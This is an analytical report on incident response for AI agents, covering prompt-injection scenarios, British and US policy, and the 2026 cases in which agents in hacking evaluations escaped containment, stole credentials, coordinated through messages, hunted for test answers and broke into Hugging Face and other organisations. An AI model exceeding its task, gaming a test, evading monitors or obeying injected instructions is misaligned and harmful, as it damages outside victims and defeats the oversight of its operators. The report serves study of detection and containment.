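The first gap it identifies is in detection. Designers of ordinary systems can usually decide in advance which events to log and what counts as abnormal. An AI system may use different documents and outside services for each request, so a log of the request and the final answer can miss the cause. In a case like the assistant that forwarded invoices, investigators need to know what the system read, which records it found, and the order in which it used each tool. The institute wants organisations to record all of this over time so that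 they can reconstruct an incident even if they can't reproduce it.

This gap may be smaller than the institute suggests. Ordinary cloud software also adds and removes components throughout the day, and engineers can already trace a single request through many of them. The institute itself recommends this kind of tracing for AI. These traces can reveal a hidden instruction, but they may not explain a strange decision made without one.

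The second gap is in containment. Security teams usually isolate a device, an account or part of a network. An AI system can spread across several of these, so isolating one may not contain the problem, and shutting them all down may interrupt work that was unaffected. The institute prefers to disconnect the smallest part that contains the problem, such as one outside service or one of an agent's tools, or to switch to another model. Developers would have to build these controls before deployment. The institute suggests keeping an up-to-date register of them, linked to a record of the system's components. This would implement in software the containment plan that In-Q-Tel recommends for every AI system.

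If staff stop only one part of a system and it is the wrong one, the system continues to do harm while they believe they have contained it. The institute puts great weight on avoiding unnecessary downtime, which is reasonable for a company whose own operations are at risk. But if an AI agent is damaging other people's systems, it would usually be safer to stop all of it first and restore the harmless parts later.

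### The warehouse agent and the other scenarios

The institute illustrates its ideas with three scenarios. In the first, which it calls the misoperation of an AI agent, a company uses an agent to plan production and arrange shipments. An outside report that the agent reads contains a hidden instruction, which leads it to order an unauthorised shipment. The warehouse line starts up in the middle of the night, and the goods have left by the time staff notice. The model's developer says the model is working normally, while the agent's supplier says only that it received an unexpected command. Neither can explain what happened, so management scales back its use of AI and returns to human-operated systems.

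In the version with good observability and controllability, another AI system analyses the agent's logs, finds the suspicious text in the report, and has the shipment blocked, while the rest of the agent's work continues. Management is so pleased that it expands the use of autonomous AI and runs the warehouse at night without staff.

Despite the word "misoperation", this incident is a prompt injection, so an attacker caused it. In the scenario closest to AI misbehaving on its own, a supplier fine-tunes a model on data from several sources, some of it mislabelled, and the customer's AI system then makes bad business decisions. The developer of the original model denies fault, and the supplier has no training records to show what went wrong. No attacker is involved, but the cause is a mistake in the data, not an agent exceeding its instructions.

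In the remaining scenario, an attacker edits the list of common questions that a call-centre AI consults, and the AI starts telling every customer that returns are free. The news spreads on social media and the warehouse fills with returned goods. As in the other two cases, several companies each know their own part of the system, but none can explain the whole incident. CISA's first exercise had a similar problem. The Japanese scenarios are short enough for a small company to discuss in an hour.

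The successful endings depend on the AI system that investigates the incident being reliable, which is an optimistic assumption. The institute calls this system "AI as an Incident Judge" and wants it to infer the cause, choose the smallest part to shut down and learn from the result. This could be much faster than waiting for a person at two in the morning. But if the judge is also a language model, the hidden instruction that misled the warehouse agent could mislead it too when it reads the same report. The institute recommends an isolated control channel that keeps working during a fault. It would be sensible to give people access to that channel and to test whether the judge can recognise an attack before relying on it.

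An incident like this can also lead to a dispute over who pays. The institute discusses a model law on automated contracts by UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law. Under the model law, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person using it for that purpose. But if the user did not reasonably expect the action, and the other party knew or should have known this, the other party cannot rely on it. If the warehouse agent's order had formed a contract with a buyer, the agent's logs could therefore help settle whether the buyer could insist on keeping the goods. This could make detailed logs worth having even if they did not speed up the response.

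The Japan AI Safety Institute leaves implementation guides and detailed procedures to later publications. In the summary edition, it states that it is not presenting a list of best practices and marks further examples as "to be added later". It also proposes a shared format for information about AI systems, a common protocol for what to stop and how to recover, and an early-warning network through which organisations could report vulnerabilities and unusual behaviour. Japan would still have to decide who runs the network and who must join. CISA's playbook partly overlaps with these proposals, as it includes instructions on whom to tell and how to label shared information.

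### Britain's plans for incidents caused by AI agents

In February 2026 a British member of parliament asked how the government coordinated preparation for a loss of control over AI, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied on 5 March. His answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described research at the AI Security Institute and up to £27 million of funding for work on making AI follow human goals. The research might help prevent an incident, but the question was about how departments would work together during one, and the answer included no response plan or exercise.

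The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has called for much more preparation. According to *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary of its recommendations by the law firm Burges Salmon, the centre wants regular tests of the whole country's readiness, with leading AI companies taking part. It also wants companies to report serious incidents and the government to have emergency powers to demand information from them, direct their actions and restrict access to a model. Shamir and colleagues' exercises support the case for a power to demand information, because the officials in them knew only what the developer chose to disclose.

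On 12 October 2026 the government announced its first steps towards a plan. Narayan's statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), concerned AI agents that "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions", so it covered incidents with no attacker. The National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport are working on how the government should respond when agents cause serious harm. The institute can draw on an incident during its own testing of AI agents, on which it has published a technical report.

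Narayan wrote that he was establishing "a specialist capability" for major incidents, but the details in his statement describe plans that officials are still developing. He said the government must be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected. He did not say who would be in charge or whether the government could order a company to stop an agent.

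The Cabinet Office's accompanying press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), gives a reason for treating these incidents separately: a major incident involving agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for, and responding would take new expertise. This is a good reason to decide in advance who may shut down an agent, because the agent could cause the damage before a committee meets. It is also a good reason to run exercises, but Narayan's statement did not announce any.

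In Britain, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), released on 15 June, offers five possible futures for officials to test their policies against. Departments had already used an earlier set this way, according to the office's foreword. The new scenarios help ministers consider whether a policy would still make sense in 2030. To rehearse their response to an AI agent that gets out of control, officials would need a scenario that unfolds over hours, with injects and named decision-makers.

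The government is also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October and would protect services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan wanted the new rules to deal better with the risk of losing control of AI, and suggested ways to report near misses and review AI incidents so that others could learn from them. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an agent failing to enter a hospital's network because it had the wrong password.

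Near misses are valuable because they are likely to be more common than disasters, and companies may be more willing to discuss them. But it is hard to decide which ones to report. Agents often fail at tasks, and if every refused password had to be reported, the serious cases would be difficult to find. A better test might be whether the agent was trying to do something its operator had prohibited. The hospital might not know what the operator had prohibited, or even that the visitor was an AI agent, so a duty that applied only to essential services would miss much of the evidence. The agent's operator and developer would have to report as well.

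The government had made more progress on using AI for defence. Two trials in 18 departments found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in government software, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the AI Security Institute had also resumed testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the Trump administration had blocked access for testers outside the United States. This work could prevent some incidents, and knowing a model before its release would help responders if it later caused trouble, but the work does not settle who would take charge of the response.

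Security companies welcomed the plans, which could increase demand for their products. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells software for managing logins, told Muncaster that the government should consider including kill switches for AI agents in the Bill. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks said that the success of compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the government defined an incident. She added that companies had reported some incidents involving agents months after they happened, and wanted companies to monitor agents as they run. Palo Alto Networks has an interest in selling such monitoring, but a company that takes months to notice what its agent has done cannot meet a reporting deadline of a day or two.

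## The summer of 2026, when AI agents were the source of the incident

Britain announced its plans after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside organisations while their developers were testing them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed such cases, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own tests. In CISA's exercises, attackers caused everything that went wrong. In the summer's incidents, nobody meant the agents to attack a real organisation. In the best-documented case, the company running the agents learned what they had done only after the victim went to the FBI.

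The best-documented cases happened during tests of hacking ability. Developers run these tests to find out what a model could do if misused. They instruct the agent to break into something, and they switch off some of the safeguards that the public version has so that it will not refuse. To keep this safe, the agent is supposed to be confined to a closed test environment, but in these cases the containment failed.

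### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents from OpenAI's tests broke into part of the systems that run the live platform. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, and had inferred that Hugging Face might store them.

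According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, stole passwords and keys, and copied four private collections of source code. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had altered the public models and datasets. Such changes could have spread the harm to a very large number of users.

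| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut the service down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
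| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies discover that they are investigating the same incident |
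| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, with the help of an AI system that sorts its security alerts. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to learn that its own agents were responsible, and it never detected the attack on Hugging Face directly. Its alert on 19 July was about what agents were doing inside its own network. While investigating the alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Willison, a software developer, reconstructed this sequence from a talk by OpenAI.

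Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agent was the source after Hugging Face's post on 16 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The sources also said the companies first made contact on 20 July, which is compatible with OpenAI's dates if the sources did not count a customer's question about its own data. If the sources are right, OpenAI waited up to four days to tell Hugging Face. OpenAI told Reuters that the reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

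### The alerts before the break-in

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders correctly traced the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test. They let the test continue, possibly because such a finding normally means that no intruder is on the network and the case can be closed. Here the test itself was the danger, so the finding should have alarmed them.

The response on 5 July was much stronger. Staff took the compromised service offline, preserved its storage for investigators, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. They reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. This roughly follows NIST's cycle of containment, eradication and recovery, and it would have been a decent response to a human intruder. But OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. According to OpenAI, the leaders in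 charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

In CISA's first exercise, in which OpenAI took part, players had to decide whether to shut down a mail filter. A facilitator could now use the alert of 27 June as an inject. Players would have to decide whether some odd network traffic was reason enough to stop a test that was running roughly as designed, and someone would have to accept the setback to the research.

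Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried commercial AI models. Their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. It advised other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need one. This precaution takes little effort, and a tabletop exercise could easily reveal the need for it if somebody asked the players which tool they would use and whether it would process the evidence.

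### How the government found out

The US government learned of the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face, which contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cited Reuters' finding that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI knew. For several days, the authorities had a report of an attack by an AI agent, while the only company able to switch the agent off did not know that it was involved.

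Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's announcement of 21 July mentions a report to CISA, though either or both companies may have reported to it confidentially. If Hugging Face sent its technical evidence only to the FBI, the 2015 information-sharing law would generally not have protected it from lawsuits.

Senior officials became involved after OpenAI disclosed the incident. A White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington the following week and expected to meet officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department.

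Congress also asked for information. In a letter of 31 July, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing. They were troubled that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time and that guardrails could keep defenders from using AI in an investigation. In September, senators of both parties sent separate inquiries, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026) reported that one set of 16 questions had a deadline of 1 October. Such inquiries can establish what went wrong, but they come too late to help contain an incident.

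Private bodies passed on warnings faster than the federal agencies, whose own guidance, the October 2026 key practices, came out about twelve weeks after OpenAI's announcement. OT-ISAC, an information-sharing centre for organisations that run industrial equipment, sent its members *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) on 24 July, three days after the announcement. It had confirmed no direct relevance to industrial systems and rated the notice informational. On 28 July the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, issued emergency guidance for heads of security.

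### Who investigated

Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists and published a detailed technical timeline on 28 July. Willison (2026) thought the timeline could serve as a crash course in modern attacks. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, which worked with its lawyers. OpenAI also invited two research organisations to study the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control.

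Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published their findings on the same day as the company's technical report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. But their study period ran from 26 June to 13 July, ending a week before OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations, so it excludes the most instructive part of the response.

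METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents, and ideally to remove parts of that data and see whether the behaviour changes. An ordinary forensic firm examines logs and hard drives and would have little reason to ask for either. Critics, by contrast, think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known non-profits and should use established incident-response firms, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). The Hugging Face case needed both kinds of expertise, because investigators had to trace the stolen credentials and explain why the agents went after them.

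ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clément Delangue, chief executive of the victim, Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to go further by releasing the details of the hack for others to study and providing computing power worth $100 million for building cyber defences. OpenAI's technical report met much of the first request.

### Anthropic's search through its own records

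OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day after finding the first worrying records. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which it described a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months.

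Anthropic's Claude models had been playing a game in which they had to break into fictional companies and find a hidden piece of text. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access.

| Model | Harm to outside organisations | What the model did when the target appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|
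| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the company was real, and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems; stole a security company's credentials and used them | Considered the possibility, then decided it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's online application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

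Anthropic told Irregular and tried to reach the three organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. The delay probably made little difference because the break-ins were weeks or months old, but it could be serious if an agent were still using stolen credentials. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic called, and by 30 July it had not managed to reach the third. Anthropic did not mention any report to a government agency in its account. It was discussing an outside review with METR.

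This reversed the order of events at Hugging Face, where the victim had found the intruder and then waited to learn who it was. The victims of Anthropic's models depended entirely on Anthropic to learn of the attacks. Anthropic had found the incidents because OpenAI announced its own, and it did so within three days of that announcement. One developer's public admission therefore worked much like a shared indicator of compromise.

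Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). OpenAI concluded that its own case was a failure of both alignment and security, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic's view is reasonable for the research model, which stopped when it worked out where it was. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised a real company in all four runs and carried on each time. The distinction affects the response because a single repair can fix a faulty test environment, but a faulty model may behave the same way wherever it is run.

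### Google, Meta and the AI Security Institute

Google and Meta also acknowledged that their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations, as CyberScoop reported in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and NPR reported on 8 August that Meta's AI had breached one outside firm during security testing.

The AI Security Institute disclosed its "unsanctioned incident" on 6 August. It involved models from both Anthropic and OpenAI and behaviour that the institute called "novel and potentially deceptive", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026). Because a public body was running the tests this time, part of the government knew about the incident without a company having to report it. The case also suggests that such incidents can happen outside commercial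 developers working under time pressure.

CyberScoop reported that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that runs millions of tests would still have many incidents, and people cannot read all the records. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests.

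### The playbook's incident checklist, filled in for Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face fits the 2025 playbook's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident fairly well. The agents had no lawful authority to enter the company's systems, which store and process AI models and data. Anthropic's victims are harder to classify because the definition requires a link to an AI system, which a company with an ordinary database might not have.

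CISA's incident checklist is for whoever has information to report, and here that information was split between two companies. The answers below come from the companies' public accounts of the incident.

| Part of the checklist | Hugging Face on 16 July | OpenAI by 26 August | Does the part work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | A confirmed intrusion, known first-hand | The same intrusion, by its own agents | Yes |
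| Detection | AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Yes |
| System and network vulnerabilities | Flaws in how it processed datasets, now closed | Flaws in a service it used for testing, reported to the maker | Yes |
| Affected AI artifacts and systems | No sign of tampering with public models | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model | With a new reading |
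| Affected users or victims | Itself; still checking partners and customers | Hugging Face and four accounts on other services | Yes |
| Broader impacts | Stolen credentials and access to internal data | Source code copied; its own network also compromised | Yes |
| Mitigations | Rebuilt servers and replaced credentials | Stopped the tests, then the research model | In part |
| Attribution | An autonomous agent system, model unknown | Its own agents, with nobody directing the attack | With a new reading |
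| Technical data | More than 17,000 recorded events | The agents' actions, messages and written reasoning | In part |

The parts that work unchanged are those a responder would fill in for any computer intrusion, such as dates, victims and stolen data. They could also have saved time. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI machine and an outside account the agents had used for storage. If Hugging Face had sent both details to CISA immediately, an analyst could have called OpenAI. This is the strongest argument from that summer for collecting such reports in one place.

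Some items in the attacker's profile need different answers when the attacker is an AI agent. The items on techniques and tools still make sense, because the agents stole credentials and moved from one machine to the next much as human intruders do. For the attacker's identity, a reporter would have to give the model, its version, the company running it and the task it was performing. The motive is also different, which changes where responders should look. Responders who suspect a criminal look for a ransom demand or stolen customer records, but these agents were looking for the answers to a test, so the files most at risk were the ones containing test data.

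Attribution is also more urgent when the attacker is an AI agent. Naming OpenAI would have let Hugging Face call a company that could turn the agent off, whereas naming a criminal gang rarely helps a victim in the first week, since the gang will not stop when asked. CISA put attribution in the eighth of nine parts, but for incidents caused by agents it belongs near the top.

CISA wrote the part on affected AI systems for models that someone has attacked, so an analyst who saw GPT-5.6 Sol listed there might assume that someone had tampered with it. The field for an adversarial prompt could mislead in a similar way, because no outsider wrote one and the text that started the agents was OpenAI's own test.

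The checklist has no separate fields for several important facts, including what instructions the agents had, which safeguards their operator had switched off, whether they were still running, and who had the authority to stop them. It also has no place for messages between agents, although these had allowed one agent's stolen passwords to reach others in separate tests. A reporter could put all of this in a covering email, but only if they already knew that CISA would need it.

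The most important omission is other copies of the model. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the tests and other work using that family of models. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. The research model had been in training during the weeks when agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, so its copies could have learned the same behaviour. Even if a victim replaces every password, another copy of the same model can find the new ones.

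Hugging Face could not have answered most of these questions. Only OpenAI, which ran the agents, could have, and it had a reason to hesitate because the 2015 information-sharing law would not protect it from being sued for the attack itself.

### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

OpenAI wrote in August that agents' behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that responding may require several specialist teams. It is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident-response plan. The procedure will set out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, who may pause a test or approve resuming it, and who coordinates notifying affected organisations.

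The most useful change is that OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 27 June they had left the test running. OpenAI believes its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may well be right, but an alert two weeks before the break-in did not prevent it.

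Altman said on 28 July that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training. The company also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

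On 19 July, the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI. A halt after 35 seconds would have prevented nearly all of that, but only if somebody had given the order at 12:03. The new system shortens the time between a decision and its effect, but most of the delay in July came before the decision. OpenAI could use exercises to practise reaching that decision faster.

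### The European Commission's questions

By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

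The Commission has stronger powers than the American bodies that wrote to OpenAI. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims happened before that date, which could complicate any attempt to punish the providers.

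Some lawyers also argue that the Act's exemption for research puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority. The argument is stronger for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells. Developers test their models with safeguards switched off, so under a broad reading of the exemption the law would apply least when the models are most dangerous to outsiders. Anthropic looked for its incidents voluntarily and published what it found. Under a narrow reading, a company that expects a fine for doing the same may search its records less carefully.

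## The October 2026 key practices for incidents caused by AI agents

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on preventing and handling incidents caused by AI agents on 16 October 2026, while the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the same kind of incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, singled out unreleased models and models running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's July tests involved both.

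The agencies add that the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. Four days later, the NSA (2026) urged every organisation that uses AI to adopt them in a press release. A bank that rents a model from a supplier could follow some of the practices, such as limiting what its agents can access. It could do little to follow others, such as watching for unauthorised copies of the model, because the supplier holds the model.

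### What counts as a control incident

The agencies call the new kind of event an "SI control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's official name for all AI. A control incident happens when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by their operator. These limits, explicit or implicit, may be policies, technical controls or security measures meant to define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight.

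Including implicit limits helps with cases like Anthropic's. A tester who believes an agent has no internet access might not think to forbid attacks on real companies. Anyone running such a test would still expect the agent to attack only the fictional ones, so an agent that breaks into a real company has gone past an implicit limit.

A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. OpenAI therefore had one by 5 July, when it found agents in control of an internal service. This definition would have given its staff a reason to examine the agents' behaviour, as well as repair the service, before restarting the tests.

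The NSA described control incidents more simply, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Unlike the formal definition, this description seems to require an effect in the real world, which might exclude an agent that only escapes its test environment. It also doesn't depend on who directed the agent, so it would include an agent that an attacker had tricked. A company deciding whether it has had a control incident should use the formal definition.

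A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. For example, if an engineer discovers that a test environment has had an open route to the internet for a week, but the records show that no agent used it, that is a near-miss. If an agent found the route and tried a hospital's login page with the wrong password, the hospital would be unharmed, but the attempt might have broken the operator's rules. It could then be a control incident, depending on whether the operator considers it significant.

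### What "uninstructed" excludes

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it. The agencies give two examples of actions that do not qualify. The first results from a prompt injection, like the instruction in white text for a mail assistant to forward invoices. The second is taken by a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody trained into it and can set off with a trigger. Because an attacker directed them, the agencies do not treat these actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

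The exclusion is sensible because the two kinds of event need different responses. After a prompt injection, responders need to find the hidden text, block it and warn others who may have received it. An uninstructed action involves no such text, so the developer has to ask why the model acted as it did and whether other copies would do the same.

But responders may not know at first which kind of event they are dealing with. To establish that nobody instructed the agent, they need to review what it read beforehand, which could be thousands of pages. The phrase "without lawful authority" in the 2025 playbook creates the same difficulty. Whichever kind of event it is, the first step is usually to stop the agent or cut off its access.

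Some events have mixed causes. An attacker might use a hidden instruction to make an agent fetch a file, and the agent might steal a colleague's password to get it. If the attacker never mentioned passwords, they directed the goal but arguably not the theft. The same reasoning applies to operators. OpenAI told its agents to complete a hacking test, but it did not instruct them to break into Hugging Face for the answers. If an instruction to reach a goal covered every step an agent took towards it, almost no action would count as uninstructed.

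Agents can also pick up instructions from non-malicious sources. For example, an agent might delete a database after finding an old maintenance note that instructs engineers to do so. Under the agencies' definition, this deletion is uninstructed, even though the agent followed written instructions, because the note's author was neither the agent's operator nor an adversary.

### The source of an incident and its target

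In a footnote, the agencies compare control incidents with NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident. The target of a cybersecurity incident is an information system or the information on it, while the source of a control incident is an AI system. A single event can therefore be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's network without instructions.

The agencies also list control incidents that need not involve a cyberattack. An agent might move physical equipment, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation. The list also includes an agent that exploits a weakness left by human error. This is an odd example, because exploiting a badly configured server is an ordinary way of breaking into one. But it shows that an operator's mistake doesn't rule out a control incident, so Anthropic's view that its own cases were closer to an operational failure would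 not exclude them from the definition.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker poisons a mail filter's training data | Yes | No |
| A hidden instruction makes an assistant forward invoices | Yes | No, an attacker directed it |
| A criminal orders an agent to break into a hospital | Yes | No, its operator directed it |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
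| A purchasing agent uses its normal access to spend far more than its operator allows | Perhaps, as a breach of policy | Yes |
| A company's chatbot gives a customer bad advice | Usually no | Usually no |

The overlap may be larger than the footnote suggests, because NIST also counts a breach of an organisation's own security policies as an incident. An agent that gets around its operator's security controls has probably broken such a policy, even if every system it touched is intact. CISA left policy breaches out of the playbook's definition, so the overlap with the playbook is smaller than with NIST's guide.

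The distinction between source and target is most useful for deciding whom to call. The target's owner can change passwords and rebuild servers, but usually only the source's operator can stop the agent and look for other copies.

### Preparing for an agent that exceeds its instructions

The ten practices fall into five stages, close to the old incident-response cycle with reporting added at the end.

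| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build the readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence; 6. Limit the damage and stop the agents |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before agents start work again |
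| Report | 8. Work with the people and companies affected; 9. Tell the government; 10. Inform the public |

The first practice has ten parts, most of which are ordinary security measures applied to AI agents. Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires. They should restrict its network connections, preferably to a short list of approved addresses, and send any traffic through a monitored gateway. Where possible, they should run agents on machines they discard after one use, so that one agent cannot leave notes or stolen passwords for the next. OpenAI's agents had passed messages to one another, and the agencies want operators to confine communication between agents to intended channels.

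NIST, NSA and CISA tie nine of the ten parts to existing security guidance, mostly by citing codes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The exception is the recommendation to give agents clear instructions about their task and its limits. Human security testers already work under such rules of engagement, but in Anthropic's tests the models had received wrong information about their surroundings. Clear instructions also make it easier to judge afterwards whether an action was uninstructed. An agent may ignore its instructions, so technical controls are still necessary.

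Two other parts deal with how far an agent could spread. The agencies want operators to find and restrict the ways an agent could persist after its task ends, especially by copying model weights (the numerical settings that make up the model) or by running a model where nobody monitors it. A shutdown order does not stop a copy that nobody knows about. The agencies also want operators to assume that agents will often find and exploit vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. Operators therefore cannot rely on one barrier, since a single badly configured service may let an agent out.

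Operators should test these controls with both people and AI systems before using them. They should let AI systems attack the controls only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. This precaution is sensible because the summer's break-ins began as tests. An agent assigned to probe the boundaries of a test environment could get past them and into a power company's network.

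### Severity scores and drills

The second practice covers the people who will have to respond. As part of it, the agencies recommend setting clear criteria for recognising control incidents and near-misses, and scoring their severity using factors such as what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems. Some of the practices may apply only to more serious incidents.

The six-level national scale rates an incident by its consequences, so an agent that tried and failed to disable its monitor would score close to zero, although its operator would have every reason to worry. Scoring behaviour as well as consequences avoids this problem. In Anthropic's cases, the research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 carried on. Two break-ins with equal damage could therefore result from quite different problems in the models.

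For now, each operator has to devise its own severity scores. The agencies list "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work, along with using AI to test the controls around critical systems. Until there is a common scale, developers may rate similar incidents differently, and a government office that receives their reports will have trouble deciding which to deal with first.

The agencies also want operators to run drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, which would require more than the discussions CISA held in 2024. A developer could, for example, trigger a realistic alert on a Friday night and time how long the on-call staff take to halt a test. Nobody can measure that delay by asking players what they would do. But the recommendation is a single sentence that doesn't suggest how often to run drills or include a role for the government or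 possible victims, so an operator could follow it without ever practising a call to another company.

A separate recommendation is for operators to set up a channel through which outsiders can report control incidents. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI machine in their evidence, and a company with such a clue needs to reach someone who can check it against current tests. A customer-support address would probably be too slow.

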